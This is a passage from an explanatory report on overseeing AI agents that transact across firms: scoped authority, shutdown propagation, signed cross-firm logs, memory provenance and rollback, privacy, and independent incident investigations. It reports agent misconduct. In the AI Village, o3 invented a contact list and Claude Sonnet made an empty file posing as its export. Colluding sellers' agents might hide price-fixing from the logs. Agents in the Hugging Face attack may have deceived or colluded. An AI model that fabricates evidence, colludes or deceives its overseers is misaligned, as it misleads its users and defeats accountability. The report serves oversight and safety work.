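The supplier needs to know what an agent may do as well as who it is. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it hands work to another agent. For example, if the procurement agent asks a sub-agent to arrange delivery, it could let the sub-agent spend $500 with one named carrier before Friday. If a false message then persuaded the sub-agent to order more servers, the payment system would reject the payment. This defends against the confused deputy problem, because the sub-agent has little authority for anyone to misuse.

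The system must also check authority when the agent acts, since a check at the start of the task may be out of date. Reid and colleagues take this advice from OWASP, a security organisation that published a top-ten list of risks for agentic applications for 2026. The list is guidance, and reading it does not show that a firm's agents handle the risks.

Frequent checks add overhead. If each grant of authority lasts an hour, the old $20,000 limit could stay in force for up to an hour after the manager corrects it, and an agent that negotiated for three days would have to renew its authority 72 times. Grants that last a day would need only three renewals, but the old limit could stay in force for up to a day. Reid and colleagues note that short-lived credentials are poorly suited to long-running agents. For the purchase, the agent could make fewer checks by negotiating freely and consulting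 the access system once, immediately before it commits to the deal.

When an owner stops an agent, its sub-agents should stop too. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent pass the shutdown signal on to them, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. This is practical inside one firm, but in an open environment nobody has the authority to shut down a copy running on someone else's computer.

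Even with valid authority and the correct limit, the agent could spend $9,000 on the wrong servers. The two firms may also use the same word differently, as when one takes "deadline" to mean the date of dispatch and the other the date of arrival. OWASP notes that an attacker could exploit such a mismatch. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before they commit, followed by a cooling-off period in which people can intervene. The delay gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive, so firms might reserve it for large or irreversible deals.

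### Logs that two firms can compare

Chan, Ezell and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring, which examines activity as it happens, from activity logs, which preserve it for later. For example, a messaging service can delete a harmful message automatically without keeping a copy of the conversation. Automatic checks like this suit clear rules, such as spending caps. Logs are better for harms that appear late, but they may have to be kept after the agent has stopped running. If a new agent continues an old one's work, an investigator may need to join the two sets of logs.

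Different parties see different parts of an agent's activity. The company that runs the agent as a service can see all its inputs and outputs. A tool's provider sees only the requests to that tool. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own hardware may leave no record with any company. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could help oversee large deployments, since these use a lot of computing power, but small ones would be much harder to notice.

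*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which human workers do not do automatically. This makes agents easier to follow than people in some ways, but they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

Reid and colleagues propose connecting logs across firms by having each firm record its own agents' actions and cryptographically sign each segment of its log. A shared identity system would show which agent each entry refers to, and the combined log would reveal any later alteration. The signature commits the firm to its account but does not prove that the account is true.

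A firm could still omit an awkward message from its log before signing it. If the other firm recorded the message, comparing the two logs would reveal the gap. This protection depends on the firms having opposing interests. Two sellers whose agents had fixed prices might both prefer to leave the conversation out, and then only a third party such as the marketplace could expose it.

Logging is further along within single firms than across them. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires a record of the full chain of actions, but systems for joining such records across firms exist only as designs. Even a complete record may not identify a single culprit, because some harms result from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues conclude that responsibility for these harms can only be assigned to all the participating agents as a group. They suggest deciding in advance which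 people will answer for the system, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive mistake.

### An auditable agent in use

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent whose harness keeps detailed records. The agent runs continuously and stores its memory in ten logs. In normal operation, the software adds entries to these logs but never changes or deletes any. It finds the current value of a stored fact by replaying the entries in order. A corrected spending limit would therefore appear as a new entry, with the old one still visible.

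A further log records every model call, tool call, safety decision and handover to a sub-agent. The software arranges these in a tree, with the message or scheduled job that started the work at the root. An investigator can trace an email from the agent back to whatever prompted it. The files are also under version control, so the operator can recover earlier states.

Brady reports on a 23-day period in which one instance of the system, with one operator, ran on 19 days. It recorded 24,035 entries in its activity log, about 1,265 per operating day. The harness handled 714 model timeouts without manual intervention, and the agent diagnosed faults in its own infrastructure.

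Unlike most of the other proposals, this one has a working example, but it comes from a case study by the system's own builder. Brady calls the evidence anecdotal and does not claim that the system is safe or that the results would carry over to other operators. The logs can record what the model received and produced, but not why its weights turned one into the other. An investigator may still be able to find an outdated spending limit from the inputs alone.

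Permanent logs also conflict with requests to delete personal data. One possible compromise is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The log would still show the order of events, but investigators could no longer read the deleted person's data.

### Provenance, expiry and rollback for memory

An activity log shows that an agent used a note, but finding out where the note came from requires a provenance record. Ding and colleagues propose five rules that should hold from the moment a system stores an item. Processing the item should not give it more authority or extend it to more people or tasks. Its source should remain attached, deletion should reach every copy, and it should be possible to trace what a rollback has to undo.

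In the AI Village, after o3 invented its list of 93 contacts, it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up. According to Reid and colleagues, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list. Other agents then took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. A label stating that Sonnet had created the file without a source would have distinguished it from a real export.

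Tests by Zhan and colleagues give labels some experimental support, and OpenClaw's developers have built a similar system into their product. In both cases, a single harness applies the labels. When a note arrives from another firm, the receiving firm must either trust the sender's label or treat the note as untrusted. The second choice is safer, but it discards some of the information that made the exchange useful.

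Stored facts also go out of date. Springdrift reduces its confidence in a fact over time according to

c(t) = c₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where c₀ is the initial confidence, t is the fact's age and h is 30 days by default. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. This is reasonable for a supplier's usual delivery time, which may gradually change. It would be a poor way to handle a spending limit, because the manager's correction should end the old limit at once, and a limit that nobody has changed should not fade. A permission needs an expiry date or an explicit cancellation.

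Restricting who can write to a shared store reduces the number of ways a bad note can spread. If ten agents can all read and write, there are 90 possible routes from one agent to another, compared with nine if only one can write. The other agents could propose entries for that agent or a person to review, but the reviewer becomes a bottleneck, and any mistake they make reaches everyone. A write limit can also fail when reading leaves a trace, as it did in OpenAI's rebuilt repository, so the limit has to cover everything the store retains.

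Rollback is the hardest of these safeguards to extend beyond one organisation. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that it is useful even if few others adopt it, because a firm can restore its own files without their help. In the purchase, the buyer could correct the note about its limit and undo any plans based on it, but it could not recall a delivery already on its way. Cancelling the order would be a new transaction that needs the supplier's consent, unless the marketplace's rules already provide a cancellation window.

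Ding and colleagues have drafted a test, AOEP-v0, that scores how well a system changes and recovers its stored state, rather than only its answers. In a pilot, they found that current memory software does not expose some of the information needed for governance. The test is an early tool for finding gaps and does not yet show that any product can recover reliably.

### Visibility, privacy and commercial secrecy

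The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers work together without opening up their internals. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, its network address and how others can log in. Other agents can then send it tasks and receive messages, progress updates and results. The protocol does not require an agent to reveal its memory, its tools or its reasoning. (Its cards are mainly a way for agents to find and contact each other, so they need not contain the test results and incident history that Chan, Ezell and colleagues had in mind.)

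In the purchase, the supplier's agent would see the order but not the manager's correction. This is bad for oversight but helps the buyer negotiate, because a supplier that knew the buyer could spend $10,000 would have less reason to offer the servers for $8,000.

Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. The buyer's agent could prove that an order was within its spending limit without revealing the limit. But a supplier that could request such a proof for any price could work out the limit. If it knew only that the limit was below $20,000, it could start by asking about $10,000 and halve the remaining range with each answer, leaving a range of less than $10 after eleven answers. The buyer should therefore provide the proof only for the final price. Reid and colleagues also warn more generally that a pattern of refusals and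 concessions can leak private information, even when no single message reveals it.

Agent logs can also record people's lives in detail, for example when an assistant reads someone's mail and makes their purchases. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running agents could use such records for surveillance. They propose limiting how much detail a party can see and how many records it can access. A regulator might routinely receive totals, and obtain a named person's records only after showing a compelling need or getting an independent adjudicator's approval.

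Keeping less data reduces the danger but can remove the evidence. When the paper was written, a "no-logging" option from Google kept logs for 72 hours. If the buyer's agent had negotiated for four days under a similar rule, the record of its only authority check would have been deleted before the agent closed the deal.

Organisations can do some joint monitoring without sharing all their data. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which the payments network Swift and 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This is encouraging, but payments follow a common format. Messages between agents are much more varied, and it is unclear how much detail organisations could leave out of the summaries they share before those summaries hid a problem.

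### Disclosure and standards

Customers and researchers without access to private logs depend on what developers publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most developers disclose little about safety and evaluations. The survey measures disclosure, so a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that does not test.

Common standards would make disclosures and logs easier to compare. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents' security and identity among other subjects. The initiative is a programme for developing standards, not a standard that firms can already follow. If standards are delayed, the large vendors may adopt different systems or implement the same one differently. Reid and colleagues warn that firms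 that have bought from different vendors may then be unable to share infrastructure.

### Independent investigations after an incident

Records are useful only if someone with enough access examines them. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

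They would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedies would address it. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was much more limited than this, and its agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

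Companies could object that full investigations are slow and expose trade secrets. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower initial inquiry could release the basic facts sooner. Confidentiality terms could protect some secrets, but they also give the company influence over what the public learns. METR has an interest in the proposal because it is an obvious candidate to carry out the investigations, though that does not weaken the case for broader access.

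Investigators also need to hear about incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 used non-public information from four large developers to document 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Reid and colleagues observe that the public incident databases mostly record harms already in the news. Failures that companies discover and contain internally rarely reach these databases, partly because they fear for their reputations. An outside body that had received reports of the early message boards at OpenAI might have recognised the pattern before the attack.

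METR's proposal mainly covers access to the developer that trained the model. In a dispute like the server purchase, the buyer, the supplier and the marketplace might instead hold the important evidence. An investigator would need access to all three, and firms are more likely to grant it if they agreed to before anything went wrong.
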